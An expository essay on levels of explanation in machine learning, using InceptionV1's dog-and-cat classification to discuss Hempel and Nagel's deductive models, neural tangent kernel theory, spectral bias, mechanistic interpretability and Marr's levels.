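# Levels of explanation in machine learning, from a single prediction to learning in general

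## Four questions about a trained network, and three ways to order the answers

Philosophers of science speak of levels of explanation when a single thing has several correct explanations that do not compete. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a volume on the subject, Robertson and Wilson (2024) give the example of a bushfire. If lightning started the fire, a discarded match almost certainly did not, so those two explanations compete. But lightning and a changing climate can both explain the same fire, one as a fact about the weather and the other as a fact about the climate.

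Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs acquire their behavior from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. An explanation in this field may address why a program gave a particular answer or why learning from data works at all. Philosophers disagree about how these two kinds of explanation are related, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a learning system consists of and what "level" means.

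### The parts of a learning system

Most of the discussion concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, the philosopher Räz (2024) divides supervised learning into five lettered parts. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers introduced in 2014, can serve as an example.

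S is the system in the world, here animals and objects and the names people have for them. D is a dataset of pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) sampled from that system, each a photo and its correct label. InceptionV1 learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos in 1,000 categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. F is the function the program learns, which takes any photo x and returns a predicted label ŷ (the hat distinguishes a prediction from the true label y). M is the model that computes F, here layers of artificial neurons joined by millions of numerical weights. O is the optimization procedure, which adjusts the weights little by little to reduce the error on the training photos.

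F and M are easy to confuse. F is only the pairing of photos with labels, and M is the machinery that produces it. Swapping two neurons in a middle layer, along with their connections, changes M but not F, because every photo still gets the same label.

Engineers hold back part of D during training and test the model on it. A model generalizes if it does well on photos it was not trained on, and this is the usual measure of whether learning succeeded.

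### Four questions and what they ask for

Now show InceptionV1 a photo of a corgi. It answers with the name of a breed; count any breed of dog as "dog" and any breed of cat as "cat". One can then ask:

1. Why did the network label this photo "dog"?
2. How does this network tell dogs from cats?
3. Why do networks of this kind do well on new photos?
4. What does any learner need in order to succeed?

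Philosophers call the thing being explained the explanandum and the thing that explains it the explanans. If a window shatters because somebody threw a rock at it, the shattering is the explanandum and the rock is the explanans. Here the explanans is a cause, but Räz also allows statistical and mathematical explanations, which the more general questions about learning may well need.

Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, lists two things that might be explained in machine learning: a specific prediction, and the whole function that a trained model performs. The first covers the corgi's label, and the second more or less covers the difference between dogs and cats. Explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, likewise has local methods for single predictions and global methods for whole models. But the list leaves out the good record of a whole model class (all the models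 that a given architecture or learning method could produce), which is a statistical fact about many functions. This record is puzzling because deep networks, those with many layers, mostly avoid overfitting, that is, capturing the accidents of their training data and failing on new data, even when they have so much freedom that we might expect it. InceptionV1, for example, has several million weights and learned from little more than a million photos. Räz found several promising proposals for why deep networks mostly avoid overfitting, but no satisfactory answer.

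The question about any learner makes no reference to networks. Candidate answers are theorems, and Räz mentions the no-free-lunch theorems, according to which, roughly, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible problems. If so, a method that succeeds must somehow suit the problems it meets. Räz hopes that a good theory of machine learning would eventually show when reasoning from past cases to new ones works and when it fails.

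Why-questions are often contrastive, meaning that they have the form "why this rather than that?", though the "rather than" may be unspoken. The answer depends on the alternative one has in mind. If the question is why InceptionV1 labeled a photo of a corgi "dog" rather than "cat", the ears and snout may settle it. If the question is why it labeled this photo "dog" but a photo of the same corgi in the snow "wolf", the place to look is the background. If the question is why InceptionV1 got the corgi right when an older network got it wrong, the comparison is between two models, and examining the photo alone won't answer it.

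Räz thinks the choice of contrast can do harm. Much research on automated decisions is about what a rejected applicant would have had to change to be accepted, which takes the predictor F for granted. Perhaps the use of F should itself be challenged, since a simpler model that people can inspect might have decided otherwise. A question with no built-in contrast leaves room for that challenge. Räz also argues that not every explanation is contrastive, because "which input led to this output?" asks for explanatory information without contrasting anything. This second argument is weaker, since the example is not a why-question and, as Räz concedes, counting it as a request for explanation stretches the chapter's working definition.

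### What explains what

Räz's main proposal is to classify explanations by their explanans as well as their explanandum. One writes down the part of the learning system that does the explaining, then an arrow, then the part it explains:

explanans type → explanandum type

This follows the way mathematicians state what kind of input a function takes and what kind of output it gives before they define it. The statement narrows down the possible functions but doesn't specify which one it is.

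A saliency map is an image that highlights the parts of a photo most relevant to its classification. For the corgi, it might highlight the ears and muzzle. The explanandum is a single output and the explanans is the trained model, so the type is M → ŷ. The optimization procedure belongs on neither side, because the same weights and photo yield the same map however the network got its weights. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, add that such a map gives a sense of what the model was sensitive to but leaves open how the model works.

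Räz's example of an explanation in terms of training is the information bottleneck method, which examines the phases a network goes through as it learns in order to explain why the resulting function generalizes. This explanation has the type {M, O} → F.

Training can also help explain a single output. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated which training photos were responsible for the predictions of two classifiers that told dogs from fish. In a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, a training photo's influence decreased with its pixel-by-pixel distance from the test photo. In a later version of the Inception network, some of the training photos that most helped it recognize a fish were of dogs. The explanans here includes the dataset, so the type is {D, M, O} → ŷ.

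Explanations of the same type can still differ. According to *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026), the standard test of a training example's importance is to remove the example, retrain the model and see how the prediction changes. Retraining takes a lot of computation, so researchers usually approximate the result. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) instead measure how much more uncertain the prediction becomes when examples are removed. Their score agrees with the older influence scores for single examples, but it gives higher scores to more varied groups, so the two approaches can select different photos to explain the same label.

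People sometimes claim that those affected by an automated decision have no interest in a model's inner workings. Räz replies that this confuses two interests, which the notation helps separate. A rejected applicant may not care to have M explained but may still need M and O to explain the rejection.

### Three orderings under one word

The types do not distinguish explanations by how general they are. F could be the function of one network or stand for the functions of thousands. People describe that difference with the word "level", which already has several other meanings. Craver (2015), in *Levels*, suggests three questions for anyone who uses the word: what is being sorted into levels, what makes one item higher than another, and what puts two items at the same level. In machine learning, answers to the first two questions give at least three orderings.

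| Ordering | What it sorts | What makes an item higher | For the classifier, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | Explanations | It covers more cases | One photo, one network, networks of this kind, all learners |
| Composition | Things | It has the lower items as parts | Neuron, circuit, network |
| Abstraction | Descriptions of one system | It leaves out more detail | A list of every weight, an outline of the steps, "it tells dogs from cats" |

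Engineers also use "level" in another sense when they call a dog-head detector a "high-level" feature and an edge detector a "low-level" one, though both are neurons. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes this usage from levels of abstraction in explanations.

The three orderings do not always run in parallel, and the classifier shows that small parts need not go with detailed descriptions and narrow claims. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked inside InceptionV1 for circuits, which they define as subgraphs of the network made up of features, often single neurons, and the weights that connect them. One circuit recognizes dog heads. Over three layers, it has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Neurons after these pathways respond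 to both directions. This is a claim about a part of a network, and the evidence for it comes from InceptionV1 alone.

The same essay describes a smaller part, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines. The researchers found these curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network as well, though they called their evidence across networks anecdotal. Claims can be very general for filters, the still smaller grids of weights that a network slides across an image. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) describes how researchers clustered millions of trained filters from one family of architectures and found a few classes, which resemble the bell-shaped Gaussian function and its derivatives. In these examples, claims about smaller parts are more general, but that is not a law either, since many neurons do something that only one network does.

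Pieces of the same kind can also differ in generality. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) broke down the image similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by how consistently it reappeared in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect recurrence. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, and 80% of the models had at least one dimension in the most widely shared quarter and at least one in the least shared quarter. A reader who knows only that a claim concerns one dimension of one model can therefore infer very little about how many models it covers.

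Some findings fall between the four questions in generality. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) searched vision transformers, a newer kind of image network, for the circuit, or set of connections, that matters to one class of photo. They replaced the signals on every other connection with those from a copy of the photo with the animal painted out, and checked whether the network still gave the right label. In one network, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy. The circuits for two breeds of corgi were much more similar to each other than to the circuit for a revolver. Such a finding is more general than an explanation of one photo's label, but it doesn't explain the whole network. The phrase "the corgi circuit" would also suggest something more exact than what was found, since circuits for the same class, found from different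 samples of photos, shared only 60 to 80% of their combined connections.

In biology, too, explanations in terms of parts are not always narrower than explanations in terms of wholes. Potochnik (2010), in *Levels of Explanation Reconceived*, compares genetic explanations of evolution with explanations based on an organism's observable traits. A model of traits can explain when in life many species begin to reproduce, whatever genes are involved. A genetic model can explain how a trait that depends on two genes spreads, whatever in the environment favors it. Each applies to cases that the other does not, so neither is more general, even though genes are parts of organisms. This also means that explanations cannot always be ranked on a single scale of generality.

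Abstraction is a separate matter again. One can describe a curve detector in two words or print its weights, and one can do the same for the whole of InceptionV1. The printout would be complete, but Beisbart and Räz point out that scientists who know all of a network's parameters still do not understand it, because the interactions among so many neurons are too complex to match up with anything recognizable in the photos. Leaving out detail does not always help either. Robertson and Wilson observe that dropping decimal places from a quantitative description gives a new descriptive level but no insight. Rounding off InceptionV1's weights makes the description more abstract, but it still describes only InceptionV1. The network's score on the test photos is a single number that leaves out nearly everything, and it also covers only one network.

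Many philosophers hold that higher-level explanations are irreplaceable because they leave out the details of lower-level ones. Clarke (2016), in *How to define levels of explanation and evaluate their indispensability*, shows that this reasoning is a template for several arguments, depending on what "lower" means. An argument that works for descriptions of one network may not work for theories about all networks.

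The dispute over the four questions is about how explanations at different levels of generality relate to each other. If researchers found out why networks of this kind do well on new photos, their theory, together with the facts about InceptionV1, might imply why the network classified the corgi as "dog". It might only constrain the explanation, by ruling out some of the things the network could have learned. It might replace the story about ears and snouts, or it might have no bearing on that story. Philosophers already disagree about which of these such a theory would do. Räz, who expects explanations of machine learning to remain of several kinds, says that the levels are not yet firmly integrated because there is no consolidated theory of deep learning.

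## The view that general theories entail particular explanations

According to one of the older views of explanation in the philosophy of science, a general theory of networks and the facts about InceptionV1 would explain the corgi's label if together they implied it. The four questions about a trained network would then form a single hierarchy of generality, since each answer would follow from a more general one and the relevant details.

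### Explanation as deduction

The philosopher Carl Hempel gave this view its standard form, the covering-law model, in a 1948 paper with Paul Oppenheim. In this model, to explain a fact is to deduce it from particular facts and at least one law. The premises must be true, and the deduction must need the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* gives the example of explaining a falling body's acceleration by deducing it from Newton's laws. A more general law can explain a narrower one in the same way, and since deductions can be chained, a sufficiently general theory might explain everything beneath it.

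Hempel also allowed explanations based on statistical laws, in which the premises make the fact being explained highly probable rather than certain. Machine learning would often need this kind of explanation, and its requirements are easy to meet. If networks like InceptionV1 reliably labeled 95% of dog photos correctly, that regularity would explain the corgi's label by Hempel's standard, without mentioning ears or snouts.

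Ernest Nagel extended the idea from single facts and laws to whole theories. Nagel's account of reduction, first published in 1949, has the same structure as Hempel's model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* points out. It has two conditions:

- **Connectability.** If the reduced theory has terms that the reducing theory lacks, bridge principles must connect the two vocabularies.
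- **Derivability.** The laws of the reduced theory must follow logically from the reducing theory, the bridge principles and any auxiliary assumptions.

The usual illustration is heat. The mechanics of molecules has no word for temperature, so nothing about temperature follows from it alone. Add the bridge principle that a gas's temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, and one can derive that heating a sealed container raises the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Nagel thought that a bridge principle could express a connection of meaning, a convention or an empirical fact. It matters a good deal which, since a convention costs nothing and an empirical claim might be false. (Whether bridge principles are even available when many different arrangements produce the same property is a dispute for the rival view that general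 explanations do not need the details.)

Derivability was too strict a requirement even for Nagel's own examples. Galileo's law gives a falling body near the ground a constant acceleration. Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases as the body falls. The two theories therefore contradict each other, so neither can entail the other, even though the discrepancy is small (gravity 10 kilometers up is about 0.3% weaker than at sea level). In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed that the reducing theory need only entail a corrected version of the old one. The corrected version has to resemble the original closely, predict more accurately, and show both why the original was wrong and why it worked so well. Nagel later accepted approximations too.

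### A physics, a biology and a psychology of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make the strongest current case that machine learning will get a theory of this sort. The theory, which they call learning mechanics, would describe how networks change during training, mostly through aggregate quantities such as the average error. They offer five lines of evidence that it is emerging, but do not claim to have it yet.

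The first line of evidence is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. In networks without nonlinear steps, for example, they can calculate the order in which training picks up the parts of a task. The second is that networks often become easier to analyze as some quantity, such as the number of neurons per layer, goes to infinity, much as the ideal gas law comes from imagining infinitely many particles. The third is that there are simple empirical laws. The best known are scaling laws for error. Another is that when a network trains on its full dataset at every step, the sharpest curvature of its error surface tends to rise until it is near 2 divided by the step size, and then stays there. The fourth concerns the settings that engineers choose before training. With the right formulas, they can tune the step size on a small network and reuse it on a much wider one. Finally,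 some behavior recurs across very different systems. For example, image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical images from the same random noise.

These five things support the program to different degrees. An empirical law that nobody has derived shows only that there may be something to derive. Simon and colleagues accept this, and compare such laws to Kepler's, which astronomers had long before Newton explained them. But their first requirement for a finished theory, that it proceed "logically from a first-principles description of neural network training", is close to Nagel's. They allow researchers to make assumptions about weights or performance along the way, but require them to eventually explain those assumptions from first principles.

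Machine learning has an advantage over physics here, because people wrote the equations that update the weights and so know them exactly. *Thoughts on learning mechanics*, an essay on the program, points out that physicists usually discovered special cases first and the deeper law later, whereas in deep learning the lowest-level law is already known. But researchers lack a way to derive anything interesting from that law, since millions of weights affect one another at every step.

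Simon and colleagues do not claim that the general theory, which they call learning mechanics, will eventually answer every question about networks. They describe it as a physics of deep learning, distinct from a biology and a psychology, and think that all three will probably be necessary. The biology is mechanistic interpretability, the study of the features and circuits inside trained networks, such as InceptionV1's dog-head circuit. The psychology is the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They think learning mechanics alone is too low-level to settle the meaning of what a network has learned. As an illustration, they point to the difficulty of writing down a mathematical function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, which they say is why people invented deep learning in the first place.

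Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activity, or that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. Simon and colleagues hope to find out when such assumptions hold and, where they do, to derive them from the training process and the statistics of the data. Their program is therefore reductionist about the general principles of interpretability, but much less so about what a particular circuit means.

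*Quick paper review*, a critical LessWrong post, argues that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithm that any particular network has learned, and so would fall short of a theory of deep learning even if it succeeded on its own terms. The post also finds the practical applications weak, apart from the methods for transferring settings between networks of different sizes. Only the first criticism counts against the entailment view, which requires the theory to explain particular networks. Simon and colleagues could accept that criticism and keep most of their position.

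### One derivation, step by step

To see what such a theory can entail, take the best-understood case. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, analyzed networks whose layers are infinitely wide. (Jacot is also one of the fourteen authors of the 2026 paper.)

In gradient descent, the usual optimization procedure, all inputs share the same weights, so a step that corrects the output for one photo also changes the output for others. The neural tangent kernel measures by how much. For two photos x and x′, take each weight θₚ, multiply the sensitivity of the output at x to that weight by the sensitivity at x′, and add up the products:

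K(x, x′) = Σₚ (∂f(x)/∂θₚ) · (∂f(x′)/∂θₚ)

Let eᵢ be the error on training photo i, meaning the target minus the output. If training minimizes half the sum of squared errors in very small steps, the chain rule gives

deᵢ/dt = −Σⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ) eⱼ

This holds for a network of any size, but it is not much use yet, because K depends on the weights and the weights keep changing. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the layers become infinitely wide, with the random initial weights scaled suitably, K settles to a fixed function and stays constant throughout training. The equation is then linear and has a standard solution. One looks for eigenvectors of K, which are patterns of error across the training photos that K merely multiplies by some number λ, the eigenvalue. Each such component shrinks independently of the rest:

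e(t) = e(0) · exp(−λt)

A made-up example with two training photos shows what the components are. The photos look alike, so each has a kernel value of 0.55 with itself and 0.45 with the other. If the errors are 1 and 1, each shrinks at a rate of 0.55 + 0.45 = 1. If they are 1 and −1, the corrections partly cancel, and each error shrinks at a rate of 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. So the shared part of the error has λ = 1 and the difference has λ = 0.1. At t = 10, exp(−10) or about 0.00005 of the shared part remains, and exp(−1) or about 0.37 of the difference. The difference takes until t = 100 to shrink by the same factor as the shared part.

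The network therefore learns to treat similar photos the same way well before it learns to tell them apart. With many photos, it likewise first learns patterns that change little between similar inputs.

Jacot and colleagues also computed the kernel's three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network with 10,000 neurons per layer, and got 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The component with the largest eigenvalue was almost constant across the images, so the network corrects its average output about forty times faster than the next component. They then trained networks of three widths on a target that differed from the starting output only along the second component. The error followed the predicted curve more closely in wider networks. Narrower networks learned somewhat faster than predicted, perhaps because their kernels grew during training.

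### What "simple" has to mean

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), Rahaman and colleagues reported that networks learn the low-frequency parts of a target, which vary slowly as the input changes, before the high-frequency parts, which vary rapidly. People often summarize this finding as "networks learn simple patterns first".

The derivation does not yet entail that, because it mentions only eigenvalues. It needs a bridge principle stating that the components with large eigenvalues are the simple ones. This principle has two parts, one connecting eigenvalues to frequency and the other connecting frequency to simplicity. The first is a mathematical claim whose truth depends on the data. The second looks like a convention in Nagel's sense, or at best a claim about what people mean by "simple".

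The view is true in at least one case. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* that if the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, the components of the function being learned are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves, and a wide two-layer network learns the lower-frequency ones faster. The difference in speed depends on the type of neuron. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues, which determine the learning speeds, fall off as a power of the frequency for ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, but exponentially for neurons with perfectly smooth response curves.

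In *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020) worked out what happens when training examples are crowded in some regions and sparse in others, as they are in real data. For inputs on a circle, the time to learn a pattern of frequency κ in a region of density p is proportional to κ²/p. A pattern of frequency 2 where the density is 1 therefore takes 4 units of time, while a pattern of frequency 4 where the density is 8 takes 2, so the network learns the high-frequency pattern first. In one of their experiments, the network needed 40 passes through the data to fit the low-frequency pattern in the sparse region, and by then it had fitted most of the high-frequency pattern in the dense one.

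This closely resembles the case of Galileo and Newton. "Low frequencies first" is strictly false, as is constant acceleration. The kernel theory entails a corrected law that includes data density, which explains why the original law worked when researchers tested it on evenly spread data. Schaffner's model fits this example better than Nagel's original model does.

Other results further weaken the connection with simplicity. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the correct label in the training data but not elsewhere. In one dataset of bird photos, for example, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of water. Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks on clustered data, features shared by more of the examples tend to have larger eigenvalues. In small nonlinear networks, saliency maps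 showed the large-eigenvalue components focusing on the background rather than the bird. Under the theorem, a watery background gets priority because many examples share it, though it may also be simpler than a bird. Changing the proportions of the training photos can therefore change the order of learning without making the backgrounds any more complicated.

A more general bridge may be possible. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found that for several sets of real images, including ImageNet, the components are close to polynomials of the pixel values. The eigenvalues depend on a polynomial's degree and on how much the images vary along the directions it uses. On this account, a model learns a pattern early if the pattern has a low degree and follows the main ways the images differ. This gives "simple"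 at least one definite meaning that researchers can measure before training. They proved the approximation only for idealized data, in limiting cases, and then checked it on real images. Simon and colleagues still list the right general notion of simplicity among the field's open problems.

### What the kernel limit reduces

In an infinitely wide network of this kind, training changes the outputs a great deal but barely changes the activity of each hidden neuron. Jacot and colleagues explain that each neuron's change shrinks toward zero as the layer widens, but there are so many neurons that the changes add up. The features inside the network stay as they were when the weights were random, so a neuron that responds to dog heads after training must already have responded to them by chance before training.

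The theory can explain the order and speed at which errors disappear, but not how a dog-head circuit forms, because no such circuit forms in the limit it describes.

A fall in a network's error can imply little about its interior, as an experiment reproduced by Simon and colleagues shows. A network with 200 hidden neurons learned to imitate one with three, and its error fell whether the researchers multiplied its output by a small factor or a large one. With the small factor, its weights grew and clustered around the three directions that the smaller network used. With the large factor, its weights hardly moved.

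The view is partly right, because in the kernel limit the theory and the training data together entail the trained network's answer to any new photo. If the network's output was zero before training, the answer is a weighted sum of the kernel values between the new photo and the training photos. In the two-photo example, if one photo shows a dog (target 1) and the other a cat (target −1), their weights are 10 and −10. A new photo with a kernel value of 0.50 with the dog and 0.45 with the cat gets 10 × 0.50 − 10 × 0.45 = 0.5, which is positive, so the network labels it "dog".

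This deduction goes from a theory of a model class to a single prediction without explaining how the network tells dogs from cats, unless "by resemblance to the training photos, as K measures it" counts as an explanation. That answer would be adequate for a kernel method, but it would miss most of what Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1, where pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads inhibit each other.

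Defenders can reply that this is the wrong limit. If the final layer's initial weights shrink faster as the network widens, the hidden features change even at infinite width, which is why Simon and colleagues prefer this second limit. But K then changes during training, so the exponential formula no longer follows, and nobody has a general solution to replace it. According to *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy* (2019), finite networks can also efficiently learn some simple functions that the fixed kernel cannot.

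Some of the kernel result seems to hold even when a network's features change. Karkada and colleagues trained ordinary networks of this kind, and the networks learned polynomials in the order that the kernel theory predicts. They observed this order rather than deriving it, but it suggests that the order of learning is less sensitive to what happens inside the network than one might expect. Schaffner later allowed for partial reductions, which cover much of a subject but fail in places, and this seems the fairest description of the kernel limit.

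### The flagpole and its shadow

An older objection to the entailment view would apply even if every derivation succeeded. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-meter flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the law that light travels in straight lines, and this deduction explains the shadow's length. One can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the angle and the same law, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 meters tall. Both deductions satisfy Hempel's model, so a deduction can satisfy the model without being an explanation.

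The kernel formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate an eigenvalue from the error that remains. If 0.37 of an error component remains at t = 10, then λ = −ln(0.37)/10, or about 0.1. This calculation measures the eigenvalue but does not explain it, because the architecture, the initial weights and the data determined it before training began.

Many philosophers, including Wesley Salmon, concluded that an explanation has to cite causes. The pole explains the shadow because it blocks the light, whereas the shadow doesn't affect the pole. This requirement also gives the right answer for the kernel, since changing the data changes λ and therefore the speed of learning, while stopping the training early doesn't change λ. But theorems about all possible learners don't obviously cite causes, so anyone who thinks they explain something will need another account of how they do it.

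Philip Kitcher tried to preserve the view that explanation is deduction. He held that a deduction explains if it belongs to the set of argument patterns that derives the most facts from the fewest patterns. We can derive the height of anything from how it was made, but only some things cast shadows from which we could derive it. Similarly, we can compute λ from the architecture and the data even for networks that nobody has trained. Bas van Fraassen argued instead that the direction of explanation depends on what the questioner wants to know. If somebody built a tower to a certain height so that its shadow would reach a certain terrace, the shadow does help explain the height. Similarly, if an engineer picks an architecture because it learns quickly, its speed helps explain the choice, although a defender of causal explanation will say that the engineer's wish for speed explains it.

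Machine learning adds a case that the flagpole example does not cover. InceptionV1's initial weights, its training photos, their order and the update rule together entail every later weight and finally the corgi's label. This deduction is complete, starts from first principles, and runs from causes to effects. But it only repeats the training run, so anyone who wanted to know whether the label depended on the order of the photos, or on the dog breeds in the dataset, would have to change something and rerun it. The formula exp(−λt) is true only of an idealized network, but it gives the effect of any change in λ without a rerun. For example, halving λ doubles the time that the corresponding part of the learning takes.

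## The view that levels are parts, algorithms and functions of one system

The kernel theory does not account for InceptionV1's dog-head circuit. Researchers who want to know how that network distinguishes dogs from cats usually look inside it. They can organize what they find using either of two accounts from the study of brains and minds. The first sorts a system's parts, the parts of those parts, and so on into levels. The second sorts descriptions of the whole system, from what it computes to its physical form. Both start from a single system, so researchers can use them without a general theory of networks.

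### Parts within parts

A mechanism is a set of parts whose organized activities together produce a behavior. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, use the eye as an example. The eye turns light into a pattern of signals in the optic nerve. One level down, a lens focuses the light on the retina, which converts it into signals. Within the retina, rods and cones change their electrical state when light reaches them. Within a rod, light activates the molecule rhodopsin, starting a chain of reactions that closes sodium channels. Each step down explains a part of the previous mechanism as a mechanism itself.

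These levels are local to one system. A rod cell is at a lower level than the retina that contains it, but it is neither above nor below a kidney cell, because neither is part of the other. Size alone doesn't put things at different levels. A virus is much smaller than the elephant it infects, but it is not a component of the elephant.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies this account to neural networks, using the curve detectors in InceptionV1. In 2021, Cammarata and colleagues traced these neurons' connections back to the pixels. They sorted the neurons in the first five layers into families and worked out what each family contributes. Filters that respond to edges at particular angles feed neurons that respond to short lines, which feed detectors for longer lines and rough curves, and these feed the curve detectors. They also set out to build the same algorithm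 into a new network from scratch. This is a demanding check, because if their description left out something essential, the new network shouldn't be able to detect curves.

Not everything inside a system belongs to the mechanism for a given behavior. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to cars, and these may have nothing to do with telling dogs from cats. Craver's test for whether a part belongs, known as mutual manipulability, has two conditions:

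- Changing the part can change the behavior of the whole.
- Changing the behavior of the whole can change what the part does.

Neuroscientists check the first condition by damaging or stimulating a brain region and watching what the person or animal does. They check the second by giving someone a task and scanning their brain. With InceptionV1, one could check the first by switching off the dog-head neurons and seeing whether the model still labels the corgi correctly, and the second by replacing the corgi with a cat and seeing whether those neurons stop activating.

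*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) describes an experiment of the first sort, in which Bau and colleagues studied a network that generates pictures of churches. They found units whose activity correlated with trees in the pictures. Switching those units off removed trees from the pictures, and switching them on added trees, without spoiling the rest of the image.

The second condition is more disputed. According to *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, Baumgartner and Casini objected in 2017 that an ideal experiment on causes requires manipulating a part and its whole independently, which nobody can do. Craver and Bechtel had already denied that the relation between part and whole is causal. On their account, the change in rhodopsin causes the rod's electrical signal but not the conversion of light into signals, because it is a stage of that conversion. If a whole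 consists of its organized parts, a change in either should show up in the other.

Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, suggests a practical reading of the second condition: change the input to the whole and see whether the part's output changes. Swapping the corgi for a cat is one such change. But Franklin-Hall argues that this reading makes the test too easy to pass. Suppose we divide a nerve cell into four chunks, end to end. Changing any chunk can change whether the cell releases its chemical signal, and stimulating the cell changes the state of every chunk. These "quarter-neurons" pass both conditions, yet no biologist would use them to explain the cell.

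The same thing can happen in a network if we assign the neurons of one layer of InceptionV1 to four groups at random. Switching off any group would probably change some labels, and a new photo would change the activity in all four. The groups would then pass the test, but we would learn nothing from them about ears or snouts. So the test can show that a part matters, but not that it is a sensible part to pick out. Franklin-Hall considers several further requirements, such as that parts have stable properties, and finds that quarter-neurons can satisfy those too.

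Franklin-Hall also asks how far down an explanation should go. Mechanists usually recommend explaining a behavior by the parts one level down. But if describing a system's parts improves an explanation, describing the parts of those parts should improve it further. In a network, this would eventually lead to a list of every weight, which nobody can understand. Mechanists can reply that people need something simpler, but then the right level depends partly on who is asking.

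### Against a single correct decomposition

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept that dependence but object to the assumption that a network has one true set of parts and that researchers will find it once their methods are good enough.

The assumption affects how people read results. Many interpretability researchers think that networks spread each feature over many neurons, so they use sparse autoencoders. These are additional networks that re-express a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The experimenter chooses settings that affect how many features the autoencoder produces. One setting might produce a single feature for dogs, while another produces separate features for terriers and corgis. This is called feature splitting, and researchers often take it as a sign that the method has not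 yet found the real features.

Williams and colleagues reply that biologists face the same situation and are not troubled by it. Some study organs and others study cells or molecules, and none of these is the only correct way to divide up an animal. The most useful division of a network depends on whether one wants to control its outputs, understand why it generalizes or detect deception. They propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

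This gives a reason to reject the four random groups, since knowing them wouldn't help anyone predict how InceptionV1 will label a new breed. Some complaints about feature splitting may still be right, though. A coarse description and a fine one can both be correct, as "dog" and "corgi" can both be correct for one photo. But if two decompositions imply different labels after the same change to the same neurons, at least one is wrong, whatever the researcher's aims.

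Some of the confusion comes from the word "feature". It can mean something in the network, such as a neuron or a direction in a layer's activity, or something in the photo, such as a snout. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. Two researchers who agree that a network represents dog heads may disagree about which neurons do it. They may also disagree about whether the same neurons represent dog heads or just a certain arrangement of fur and dark spots.

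### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed a different set of levels in 1982, in work on vision. The computational level concerns what a system computes and why that is appropriate. The algorithmic level concerns the steps the system follows, and the implementational level concerns their physical form. One of Marr's examples was a cash register. It computes sums, which is appropriate because a customer owes the total of the prices. It might add the digits from right to left and carry, using gears or a chip.

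Craver points out that computation, algorithm and hardware are three ways of describing one whole system in its surroundings, so they are not levels of parts. A gear is part of the cash register, but the register's adding procedure is not a part in the same sense. The surroundings matter because the same algorithm can compute different things. For example, a machine that subtracts does division if the people around it give it logarithms. The logarithm of 100 is 2 and the logarithm of 10 is 1, so the machine subtracts 1 from 2 and gets 1, which is the logarithm of 100 divided by 10.

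Zednik uses Marr's levels to sort the questions people ask about opaque models, with a program that scores loan applicants as the example:

| Marr's level | Question | For the loan program |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does it do? | Which risk score does it give for each combination of inputs? |
| Computational | Why does it do that? | Which facts about people and repayment does the score track? |
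| Algorithmic | How does it do it? | What intermediate categories and steps does it use? |
| Implementational | Where does it happen? | Which hardware carries out the steps? |

A bank teller mostly needs to know what the program does. Applicants and regulators are more likely to ask why, for example because they suspect it associates a foreign birthplace with risk. Engineers who want to change its behavior have to ask how, and sometimes where. Zednik points out that one answers a why-question by looking at the people and the data around the machine rather than inside it.

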